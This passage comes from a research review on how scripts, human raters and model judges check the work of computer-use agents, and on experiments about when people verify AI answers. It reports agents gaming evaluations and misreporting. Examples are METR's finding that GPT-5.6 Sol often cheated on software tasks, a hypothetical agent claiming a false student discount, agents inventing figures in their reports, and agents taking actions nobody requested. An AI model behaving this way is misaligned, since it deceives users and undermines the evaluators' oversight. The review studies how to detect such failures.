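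Writing the scripts is the main expense, since every task needs its own. Lv and colleagues automate this with three model-based agents. One proposes a task and its script, another reviews the wording and logic, and a third tries the task on a live system to see whether the goal is reachable and the script scores it correctly. The process produced more than 24,000 tasks. It would not help check a one-off booking, because a script for "the cheapest suitable flight" must specify which flight that was.

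Scripts often reject valid solutions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined runs that five tests had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In most of these cases the agent had succeeded, and in the rest the task was broken. WebArena, which matches answers against an expected text, failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. In OSWorld, 14.0% of the audited failures were valid solutions that the script did not allow for.

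Scripts also go out of date, and some are too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that changes to websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, which lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 percentage points. In other tests, some tasks count as complete if the system is left unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes.

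A faulty script can also make an accurate judge look inaccurate. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with the scripts of a revised OSWorld and with human verdicts on the same runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, the scripts also passed 79.2% of the runs the judge had passed, while people passed 94.0% of them. Across all runs, the scripts passed 55.9% and people passed about 66%, a figure calculated from the judge's published scores.

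### Human raters

A person can recognise a solution that nobody foresaw, but reading a long trajectory is slow. For *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) paid professionals to record themselves carrying out written instructions on a computer, typically in about 120 steps. Reviewers then spent just over three hours on each recording, over several passes, which would cost about £47 at the traveller's £15 an hour. They still had unresolved doubts about 327 of the 850 recordings, so they did not use those as examples of success.

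Raters also disagree with one another. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, a Microsoft paper, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had pairs of trained raters judge the same runs of a web agent. The two raters agreed in 79.6% of runs on whether the agent had achieved the user's goal (Cohen's kappa of 0.57), and in 72.8% on whether it had gone about the task properly (kappa of 0.45).

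When these raters erred, they were usually too generous. After seeing an automated judge's reasoning, they changed 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. A rater passed it because it had set the right filters and sorted by price, but the judge found a cheaper car visible in the filtered results. An ordinary user reading one trajectory lacks the help these raters had from practice runs and a second rater.

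### Early model judges

WebVoyager, a 2024 test of web agents, included a judge built on GPT-4V. The judge received the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the full list of actions. On 300 tasks, it agreed with people 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. WebJudge, from 2025, leaves out the final answer because the agent may have invented it. It extracts the key points of the request, picks the most relevant screenshots and reads them alongside the agent's actions.

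AgentRewardBench, also from 2025, tested such judges on 1,302 runs that experts had labelled. No judge exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures by the experts' labels. Those labels are open to dispute too. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs labelled successful and considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot but chose one showing a mobile screenshot.

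### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier to catch errors of this kind. It first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, using only the user's request. An earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and tended to produce criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. Other early rubrics included criteria the user hadn't asked for. For a task to find a concert and look up songs by its performers, the rubric took off points for missing ticket details and web links.

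For the rewritten Lisbon request, the rubric might look like this (the points are invented):

- searching for flights on the right route, date and hours: 3 points
- keeping the total, with the bag, within £150: 3 points
- choosing the lowest qualifying total: 4 points
- buying nothing if no flight qualifies: 2 points, counted only if that happens

The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and examines the most relevant few for each, so a price that appeared briefly at step 12 still counts at step 60. It scores the rubric once from the agent's own text and again with the screenshots, and a difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim. In one run, the agent reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper when the page it had opened gave 2.8%. The verifier also fails the agent if it never looked where the answer might be, as when it named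 the best hockey team in a conference after viewing only one of the two divisions.

The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available

The outcome is a separate yes or no on whether the user's goal was met. Suppose the agent buys the £118 ticket although a qualifying £109 flight was on the screen. It earns 6 of 10 points, a process score of 0.6, and the outcome is a failure. If it chooses the £109 flight but the airline's payment page is down, and it reports this clearly, it can earn all 10 points, but the outcome is still a failure. The traveller has no suitable ticket in either case, but a developer needs to tell the two cases apart to improve the agent.

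Last, the judge looks for side effects the user didn't request, which no rubric can list in advance. In one run, the user wanted a comparison of delivery times for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. The judge usually marks the outcome as a failure when it finds such a side effect, even if the agent did the requested task correctly. Judging a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 calls to a language model.

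### How many failures get through

The paper's abstract reports false positive rates "near zero", compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and 22% for WebJudge. The table applies the published rates for outcomes, including the share of successful runs that each judge rejects, to a hypothetical agent that fails 40 of 100 runs.

| Judge | False positive rate | Failures passed, of 40 | Successes rejected, of 60 | Failures among passed runs |
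|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 18 | 14 | 28% |
| WebJudge | 22% | 9 | 20 | 18% |
| Universal Verifier, external raters | 8% | 3 | 19 | 7% |
| Universal Verifier, Microsoft's raters | 1% | 0 or 1 | 19 | 1% |

The Universal Verifier seldom accepts a bad run, but it rejects nearly a third of the good ones. That may be acceptable if the user responds to a rejection only by checking the run herself. A rejection alone would be a poor reason to do something she can't undo, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket.

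The headline comparison also uses different underlying models. The Universal Verifier ran on GPT-5.2, while WebVoyager's judge ran on GPT-4o and WebJudge on o4-mini, which are both older models. Rosset and colleagues also ran the older judges on GPT-5.2 and, in another test, their own verifier on the older models. The next table combines these results for outcomes. The kappas and the share of successes rejected come from Microsoft's own 140 runs.

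| Judge and model | False positives, Microsoft's runs | Successes rejected | Kappa | False positives, external runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 | not tested |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% |
| Universal Verifier, o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 | not tested |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% |
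| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% |

Most of the fall in the false positive rate from 45% to 1% comes from the newer model, which cuts the rate for WebVoyager's judge to 10% with no change in design. But that model mainly makes the older judges stricter, so they also reject many more good runs. The new design improves overall agreement, measured by kappa, whichever model it runs on. The paper's claim that the advantage comes from the design is therefore right for kappa, but only partly right for false positives.

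The labels also favour the verifier, because Microsoft's annotators labelled the 140 runs using the guidelines the verifier is based on, and the verifier's designer tuned it against those labels over 32 experiments. The published false positive rates are multiples of 1/59, which implies that only 59 of the runs were failures. Even if the verifier had passed none of them, its true false positive rate could be as high as 5%.

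Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. For the 106 external runs, this comparison uses labels people gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. Against the labels they gave before seeing it, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, while the raters' kappa with each other was 0.57. Some of the later agreement must come from raters correcting their mistakes, as with the Porsche, and some may come from raters deferring to the verifier. The false positive rate was about 5% even against the earlier labels, so the low rate does not depend on raters having seen the verdict.

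A single agreement figure may not show which errors a judge makes. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to select runs for training agents, and people agreed with the judge on 87 of 100 runs it had passed. This suggests that about 13% of its passes were wrong, though most of the disputed cases were borderline. The audit included no runs the judge had rejected, so it can't measure how many failures the judge caught. The judge also had an easier task than a user does, because the system rewrote the request when the agent strayed from it. For example, if the task asked for font size 20 and the agent chose 19, the system could change the task to ask for 19. The run could still be a usable training example, but it would not give a user the size 20 they asked for.

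### Long tasks and judges that search the record

The recordings that took three hours each to review became AgentHorizon, a test of judges on long tasks. Lù and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement, and people recorded a run for each instruction. Swapping the recordings within a pair gives runs that look competent but carry out the wrong request. In one, the user wanted a logo with a triangle, but the finished logo has a pentagon. The test contains 523 matched runs and 850 mismatched ones.

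The final screenshot is little help with such near misses. A judge that saw only that screenshot and the instruction scored 49.1%, no better than guessing. Lù and colleagues therefore compared direct judges, which receive the whole record at once, with searching judges, which can open the action log and any screenshots they choose. The table shows results for five of the searching judges on the harder part of the test, with the average price per run over the whole test. Accuracy on the easier part is the average of the rates for matched and mismatched runs.

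| Judge | Matched runs accepted | Mismatched runs passed | Accuracy on easier part | Price per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 10% | 93% | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 10% | 86% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 25% | 95% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67% | 29% | 91% | $0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 39% | 88% | $0.12 |

The harder part consists of runs that three other models often misjudged, so judges make more errors on it than they would on a mixed set. GPT-5.5 had the best average there, 80.9% with searching, up from 68.6% without it. Searching lowered the average of Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 77.6% to 70.4%. The mismatches come from competent people, whereas agents also fail in cruder ways, such as getting stuck in a loop.

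Judges were worst at naming side effects. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 78% of failures to achieve the main goal but only 24% of harmful side effects, and no other searching judge identified more than 13% of the side effects. Some judges that missed a side effect may still have rejected the run but given the wrong reason. However, Claude Opus 4.7 passed one run in which the agent sent an update to a channel read by the entire staff, although the user had not asked for that.

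GPT-5.5's verdict costs about 30p, little more than the value of a minute of the traveller's time. In the earlier example of 100 runs, at its rates on the harder part, it would reject 36 of the 40 failures and 17 of the 60 successes. A user who read only the rejected runs would read 53 instead of 100 and miss about 4 failures among the 47 she skipped.

A recording can also lack the decisive evidence, so the judge built by Cui and colleagues can inspect the live system after the run. It looks at the last screenshot first, then at earlier ones if it is unsure, and only then opens files, runs commands or clicks through the programs itself. If the task was to buy a book, it can open the order page. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both agent and judge, the judge's verdicts matched human verdicts in 92.9% of runs, and the published scores imply a false positive rate of 11% to 12%.

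Cui and colleagues argue that checking is easier than doing, because the same model completed 55.9% of the tasks as an agent and was right 83.1% of the time as a judge, with the scripts as the standard. The two figures are hard to compare, because a judge only has to answer yes or no, and one that passed every run would have been right 55.9% of the time. The judge did need fewer steps, averaging 17 to the agent's 28. Without access to the live system, it needed only six, but its accuracy fell to 78.5%. Checking a real booking with live access would mean letting a second program into the traveller's account, preferably with read-only access.

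### Which departures a user forgives

The Universal Verifier judges the outcome by the question "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" The answer depends on which deviations users would accept, and Rosset and colleagues assume that a user cares most about the main purpose of the request. Someone who wants a restaurant table will accept a booking through OpenTable even if she mentioned its rival Resy. Most users won't mind a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, but they would mind an extended warranty they had not ordered.

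These guesses about users' preferences are sensible, but they may be wrong. A traveller may name the airline's own site because a ticket bought elsewhere is harder to change. If the agent uses a reseller, the verifier may still pass the run because her main purpose is met. The paper allows for users who insist on a platform, but apparently doesn't count naming one in the request as insisting on it.

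The guesses also account for part of the verifier's agreement with people. Its designer noticed that an early version failed runs over minor faults, and added an instruction to separate these from critical failures. Changes of this kind produced some of the largest gains in kappa. The verifier's instructions are now about 2,000 lines long. Rosset and colleagues also had an AI research agent write the instructions from scratch. The agent reached about 70% of the designer's result in 5% of the time, but it mostly made narrow fixes for individual cases. A judge agrees with raters more when it learns which faults they let pass, but a particular user may be stricter or more relaxed than the raters.

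When an agent fills a gap in a request with an assumption instead of asking, the verifier is meant to fail the run if the result does not match what the user intended. But the record may not show her intention. With the original request for "the cheapest suitable flight", the record includes the £109 offer from the small airline, but the judge still has to guess whether that airline suits her. With the rewritten request, it only has to compare totals, as it did with the Porsche. A judge is most useful for checking preferences the user has already stated.

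### Whether a judge shares the agent's defaults

If an agent leans towards a famous airline because of its training, a judge with similar training may accept that choice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this danger is real, though it tested other kinds of task. When models marked other models' answers, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

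Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of ten model judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would be worth as much is

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Here it gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about two independent votes and did no better than its best member.

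Automated judges may make the same mistakes for reasons other than shared training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised scoring systems from two companies and found that both kinds tended to make the same mistakes. The paper suggests that the judges may all have read the criteria too literally, or that the human raters followed unwritten conventions. Its data cannot separate these causes from shared training.

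None of these experiments involved an agent choosing products, so the claim that judges share agents' shopping habits is still an inference. A test would need one agent and one judge from each of two providers. Both judges would score both agents in a shop where the tester swaps the brand names. If each judge was more lenient towards wrong choices by its own provider's agent, and the leniency followed the brand names when they were swapped, shared defaults would be the likely reason.

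A judge can have a low overall false positive rate and still pass many of the failures caused by a default it shares with the agent. Suppose it passes 5% of failures caused by misreading and 50% of those caused by a shared default. In a test with 36 misreadings and 4 wrong defaults, it passes just under 10% of the 40 failures. In a shop where 30 of the 40 failures come from defaults, it passes about 39%. Published rates come mostly from tasks with a definite goal, where defaults matter less. A judge from another provider may share fewer defaults with the agent, but the results of Hossain and colleagues give little reason to expect the overlap to disappear. A price limit is a better safeguard because checking it doesn't depend on taste.

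### When cheating counts as success

The score for a run can depend on a rule about what counts, even when everyone agrees on what happened. On 26 June 2026, the non-profit research group METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models more than 100 software tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard setup.

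Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that it rises to more than 270 hours if the cheating runs count as successes. METR doesn't consider its test reliable for time horizons that long. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR detects cheating, since a run with undetected cheating can still count as a success.

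A script that tests only the end state cannot make this distinction. Suppose the traveller's agent cuts the £109 fare to £95 by ticking a student discount box, although she is not a student. The ticket exists, the total is within £150 and no qualifying flight is cheaper, so the script would pass the run. A judge that reads the trajectory could detect the ticked box, but only if a false statement counts as a failure under its criteria.

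Testers have to decide which loopholes count as cheating, because counting all of them would penalise Opus 4.5 for using the airline-policy gap that served its customer better, and counting none would reward the false discount. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of another agent test, recommends publishing both the original and corrected scores, with the rules for the correction. Readers can then see how much of an agent's success depends on a rule they might not accept.

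## Experiments on people who check AI work

Even with a very good automated judge, the user still decides how much of the work to check herself. In the formal model of checking effort described earlier, she weighs the effort a check takes against what it could save her. Experiments can test this assumption by changing the effort or the reward and counting how many wrong answers people accept.

Showing people an AI's reasons generally didn't make them better at rejecting its mistakes. Earlier research mostly attributed this overreliance to habits of mind, such as anchoring on the first answer they see or trusting an AI more just because it gives an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested another reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In the earlier experiments, checking the explanation often took about as much work as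 doing the task alone. For example, checking an AI's answer to a reading comprehension question requires reading the passage, with or without an explanation. People may have ignored the explanations because using them saved no effort.

### Mazes in which the cost of checking varies

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five maze-solving studies with 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them, correctly 80% of the time. In a pilot, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so neither they nor the AI was clearly more reliable. A participant who saw only the AI's answer had to solve the maze to check it. Other participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, and whenever the AI was wrong, the line ran through a wall.

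The table shows how each change affected the odds of accepting a wrong answer. A figure of 0.5 would mean that the odds halved. (The conversion treats the published estimates as log-odds, which fits their range.)

| Change | Maze | People | Odds multiplied by (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, no route shown | both | 85 | 53 (13 to 240) |
| Highlighted route instead of none | easy | 170 | 0.85 (0.11 to 5.4) |
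| Highlighted route instead of none | medium | 170 | 0.40 (0.12 to 1.4) |
| Highlighted route instead of none | hard | 170 | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.41) |
| Highlighted route instead of written | medium | 170 | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.57) |
| Highlighted route instead of written | hard | 170 | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.50) |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | hard | 114 | 0.39 (0.23 to 0.66) |

The highlighted route clearly helped only in the hard maze, where it saved the most work. The written route gave the same information in a list of moves ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves. With that version, they accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no route, so the benefit depended on how easily people could use the explanation.

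People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a correct one was large enough to pay for the effort of finding it. At the studies' usual pay of 20 cents a minute, one cent pays for three seconds of work and 50 cents for two and a half minutes. The bonus's effect is the most direct evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, because the bonus changed neither the maze nor the AI.

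An exploratory study made errors almost impossible to miss by turning the line blue where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version were each shown about three wrong answers from the AI, and they accepted none of them. That is only about 45 chances to accept a wrong answer, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an AI's answer when they know it is wrong.

In the last study, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people would give up for an explanation. Seventy-six people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with the route shown for fewer credits. The offer rose or fell after each choice until the person was nearly indifferent between the two. People gave up about 17 more credits for the route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. Nineteen credits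 were worth just under two cents, which a participant earned in about six seconds. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the printed formula for adjusting the offer sometimes moves it the wrong way. For example, after two choices of the easier task in a row, it raises the offer from 25 to 37.5 credits when it should lower it.

These results support the cost-benefit account in a setting that favors it. Every maze has one right exit, and Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately made the explanations perfect, so a wrong answer always came with a visible fault. An agent's description of its own work may not reveal the mistakes in that work.

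### When an explanation works as a check

In their theory paper *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally that an explanation improves a person's decisions to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. They consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. For example, a list of the words that most influenced an AI's verdict on a product review may be accurate, but it does not show whether the review is fake.

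If a check is quick and reliable, a person and an AI can do better together than either would alone. The AI in the maze experiment was right 80% of the time. Suppose a person accepts all its correct answers, spots every wrong one and solves those mazes herself with her usual 83.5% success. Together they would be right in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.835, or 96.7%, of mazes, and she would have to solve only one maze in five.

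Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. It did in five, including the mazes and some trivia questions, and in all of these the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were published. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations before seeing the results.

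They also point out that a legal route proves the maze has a way out, but an illegal route doesn't prove there is none. The table of the five lowest totals in the rewritten Lisbon request has a similar limit, because it can only include offers the agent found. If the agent never loaded the £109 offer, the table would be wrong but still look convincing.

Later findings are mostly consistent with the two papers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people treat false statements from systems such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's knowledge tool. People relied less on wrong answers that cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas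 an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Much of the review's evidence about checking is indirect. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. By their classification, all 18 studies examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When people in the other studies rejected a wrong answer, they may have checked it or simply distrusted the AI. Few of the studies involved advisers that real organisations had deployed, and the review does not combine the results into one effect size.

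### A faster way to read an agent's record

An agent's trajectory is a much longer explanation than a line through a maze. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check trajectories in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent uses a web browser while the user watches or intervenes. It reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

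The first study used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Users and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten collections of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent's most common error in the aquarium task was to estimate the youth price after failing to find it. It did this in six runs, and three of those users noticed. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. The request didn't mention where the family lived, so this was a default choice of the kind described earlier. It appeared in a record that participants found long and repetitive.

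The second study compared three shorter displays made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. They took about nine minutes per wrong answer with the specification, seven with the flowchart and five with the summary. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

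For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the requirements and assumptions into the full record, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

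| | Standard display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the user caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when the user missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

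People found errors 41 seconds faster with the new display, although the interval for that difference includes zero. The clearest effect was that people who missed an error were more confident in their verdict.

People gave 48 verdicts with each display, and 35 were correct with the standard display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not help this group catch any more errors. The two additional correct verdicts came from right answers that people had rejected with the standard display.

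This contrasts with the mazes, where an easier check exposed more errors. One likely reason is that the new display let users read the agent's claims more quickly but didn't help them tell false claims from true ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the display's notes by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. In a maze, a line through a wall is visibly wrong. Participants checking the agent's work could also use the browser freely, and many did the task again themselves, which may have evened out the results.

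The list of assumptions may be more useful in ordinary life than in the experiment, because a user already knows the facts about herself and can judge an assumption about them in seconds. One participant liked seeing that the agent had picked the most common breed for a question about dogs. Others disagreed with an assumption and would have changed it.

### Checking before the agent acts

A user can also check the plan before the agent carries it out, when mistakes are still easy to fix. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. One group of participants could edit the plan, a second could approve or correct each step, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

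| Task | Neither | Edits plan | Approves steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm settings | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Full involvement raised the average by two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Gains on some tasks largely cancelled out losses on others. In the Japan trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and approving each step let users correct this. In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and some users made it worse by editing it. User involvement helps most where the agent is likely to fail, but users would need to know in advance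 where that is.

Involvement did not make people better at telling good plans from bad ones either. The plans for the first three tasks were flawed, yet 79% to 97% of participants in the groups that could not edit them said they trusted each one. Across all six tasks, trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time in every group. He et al. also found that involvement increased users' mental load.

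Some of the flaws would have been hard for anyone to spot. In the currency task, the plan put two exchanges into one step, but the system could carry out only one action per step. A participant who remembered the tutorial could split the step, but the plan would have looked fine to anyone else. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which developers have long since replaced, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The difficulty of recognising a bad plan that sounds sensible is more likely to persist.

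### Cues that prompt a check

Making checking easier cannot help a user who never thinks to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them incorrectly. A button next to the chatbot opened a web search for the question. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited, which is better evidence than asking them afterwards whether they had checked.

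Participants could check an answer with one click. Of these participants, 82 consulted a source other than an AI on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. People were not detectably more or less likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who reported more trust in chatbots checked less often, but they filled in the questionnaire after the task, so some may have reported low trust because they had just found an error in the chatbot's answers. People checked more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

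The chatbot used either a neutral style or a warm style that included emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". The warm style did not detectably change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer (95% interval about 1.1 to 3.9). The evidence is fairly weak, because the effect on agreement was not significant when Yazan and colleagues combined right and wrong answers, and the warm style did not significantly reduce accuracy on questions the chatbot got wrong.

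A warning is the easiest cue for a company to add, and probably the least useful. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, information about where a particular AI tends to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. This makes sense, because a warning that applies to every answer doesn't help the user decide which one to check. A shopping agent could instead warn users that it often misreads baggage rules. The review found no study that compared how closely people check different kinds of content, such as prices and medical advice, so nobody has shown that people, without help, focus their checking where an AI tends to fail.

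An agent can also express doubt about a particular answer. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, studied phrases such as "I'm not sure…" in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that such phrases motivate users to verify, and they report positive effects on user experience. Users who verified through the agent's explanation reported less trust and reliance than those who checked its sources, but found the process smoother. Reading an explanation to look for mistakes is different from merely seeing one, which may be why this result differs from the finding that explanations increase reliance. These results are self-reported, and lower reliance is an improvement only if users mainly rely less on wrong answers.

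Other designs force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people using such designs accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so companies have little commercial reason to adopt them.

### Why people let errors through

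Low checking has at least three possible explanations. Users may skip checks that aren't worth the effort. They may show automation bias, a tendency to accept what a machine produces without looking for evidence against it. Or they may look for the error but be unable to find it.

The maze experiments favour the first explanation. A 50-cent bonus more than halved the odds of accepting a wrong answer. Automation bias alone does not predict this effect, and neither does inability, unless the bonus made people try harder. Some users in the Magentic-UI studies knowingly saved effort. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

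Saving effort may even explain why the 63 people in the chatbot experiment never looked beyond an AI. A correct answer earned them 10p, the same as 29 seconds of work at the study's pay of £12.50 an hour. If they knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time and that a search would always correct it, searching would earn them an extra 5p on average, or about 14 seconds' pay. Few people could check an answer that quickly. The 82 who checked every time are harder to explain, unless they cared about being right for its own sake or wanted to be good participants.

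The warm chatbot experiment is the best evidence of a bias. Emojis don't change the effort of a web search or the reward for a correct answer, yet people apparently agreed with more of the wrong answers. Explanations that increase trust without making an answer easier to check are also evidence of a bias. But the result with the blue line in the maze limits how strong this bias can be, since nobody who could plainly see the error accepted it.

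The evidence on agents points most clearly to people being unable to spot errors. In the last Magentic-UI study, people spent about four minutes on a wrong answer whether they approved it or caught the error. With the standard display they spent 252 seconds on the errors they missed and 271 on those they caught, and with the new display 234 and 230. A researcher was present and the task was to judge correctness, so they probably tried harder than they would at home. In the plan-then-execute study, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans did so, and their edits lowered the average quality of the plans. In the chatbot experiment, visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm them.

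Consulting other AI tools predicted higher accuracy, but mainly when the chatbot had been right. When it had been wrong, the benefit was too small to distinguish from zero. A second AI may therefore be better at helping users confirm a correct answer than at helping them notice a wrong one.

Standard measures of overreliance cannot separate a user who trusts the AI too much from one who trusts it about the right amount but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to do so. They look only at cases where the person's own choice differs from the AI's, and split what she loses into two parts:

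reliance loss = (R − R_m) / Δ

discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / Δ

Here B is her actual score, and R is the best score anyone could get by choosing between the two answers with the information available. R_m is the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as she does. Δ is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case instead of always following the better of the two.

Suppose a user and her agent prefer different flights on 100 trips. The agent's choice is better on 60 of them and hers on 40, and the available information is enough to tell which. Always following the agent gives 60 good choices and perfect judgement gives 100, so R is 100 and Δ is 40. She follows the agent 60 times, which is the right number, but its flight is better on only 40 of those trips. She makes 40 good choices by following the agent and 20 by overruling it, so B is 60. Someone who followed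 the agent 60 times and picked the right trips would score 100, so R_m is 100. Her reliance loss is zero and her discrimination loss is 40/40, or 1. By the usual measures, she has 20 cases of overreliance and 20 of underreliance, but telling her to trust the agent more or less would not help, because she needs a better way to tell which flight is better.

This method requires researchers to record each person's own choice before she sees the AI's answer. Neither Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues nor He and colleagues did so, and neither study varied the reward or charged people for looking. He and colleagues paid everyone the same bonus of 5p for each good plan and correct result, or about 22 seconds' pay at their hourly rate. The two studies therefore cannot show how much an agent's users respond to the cost of checking.

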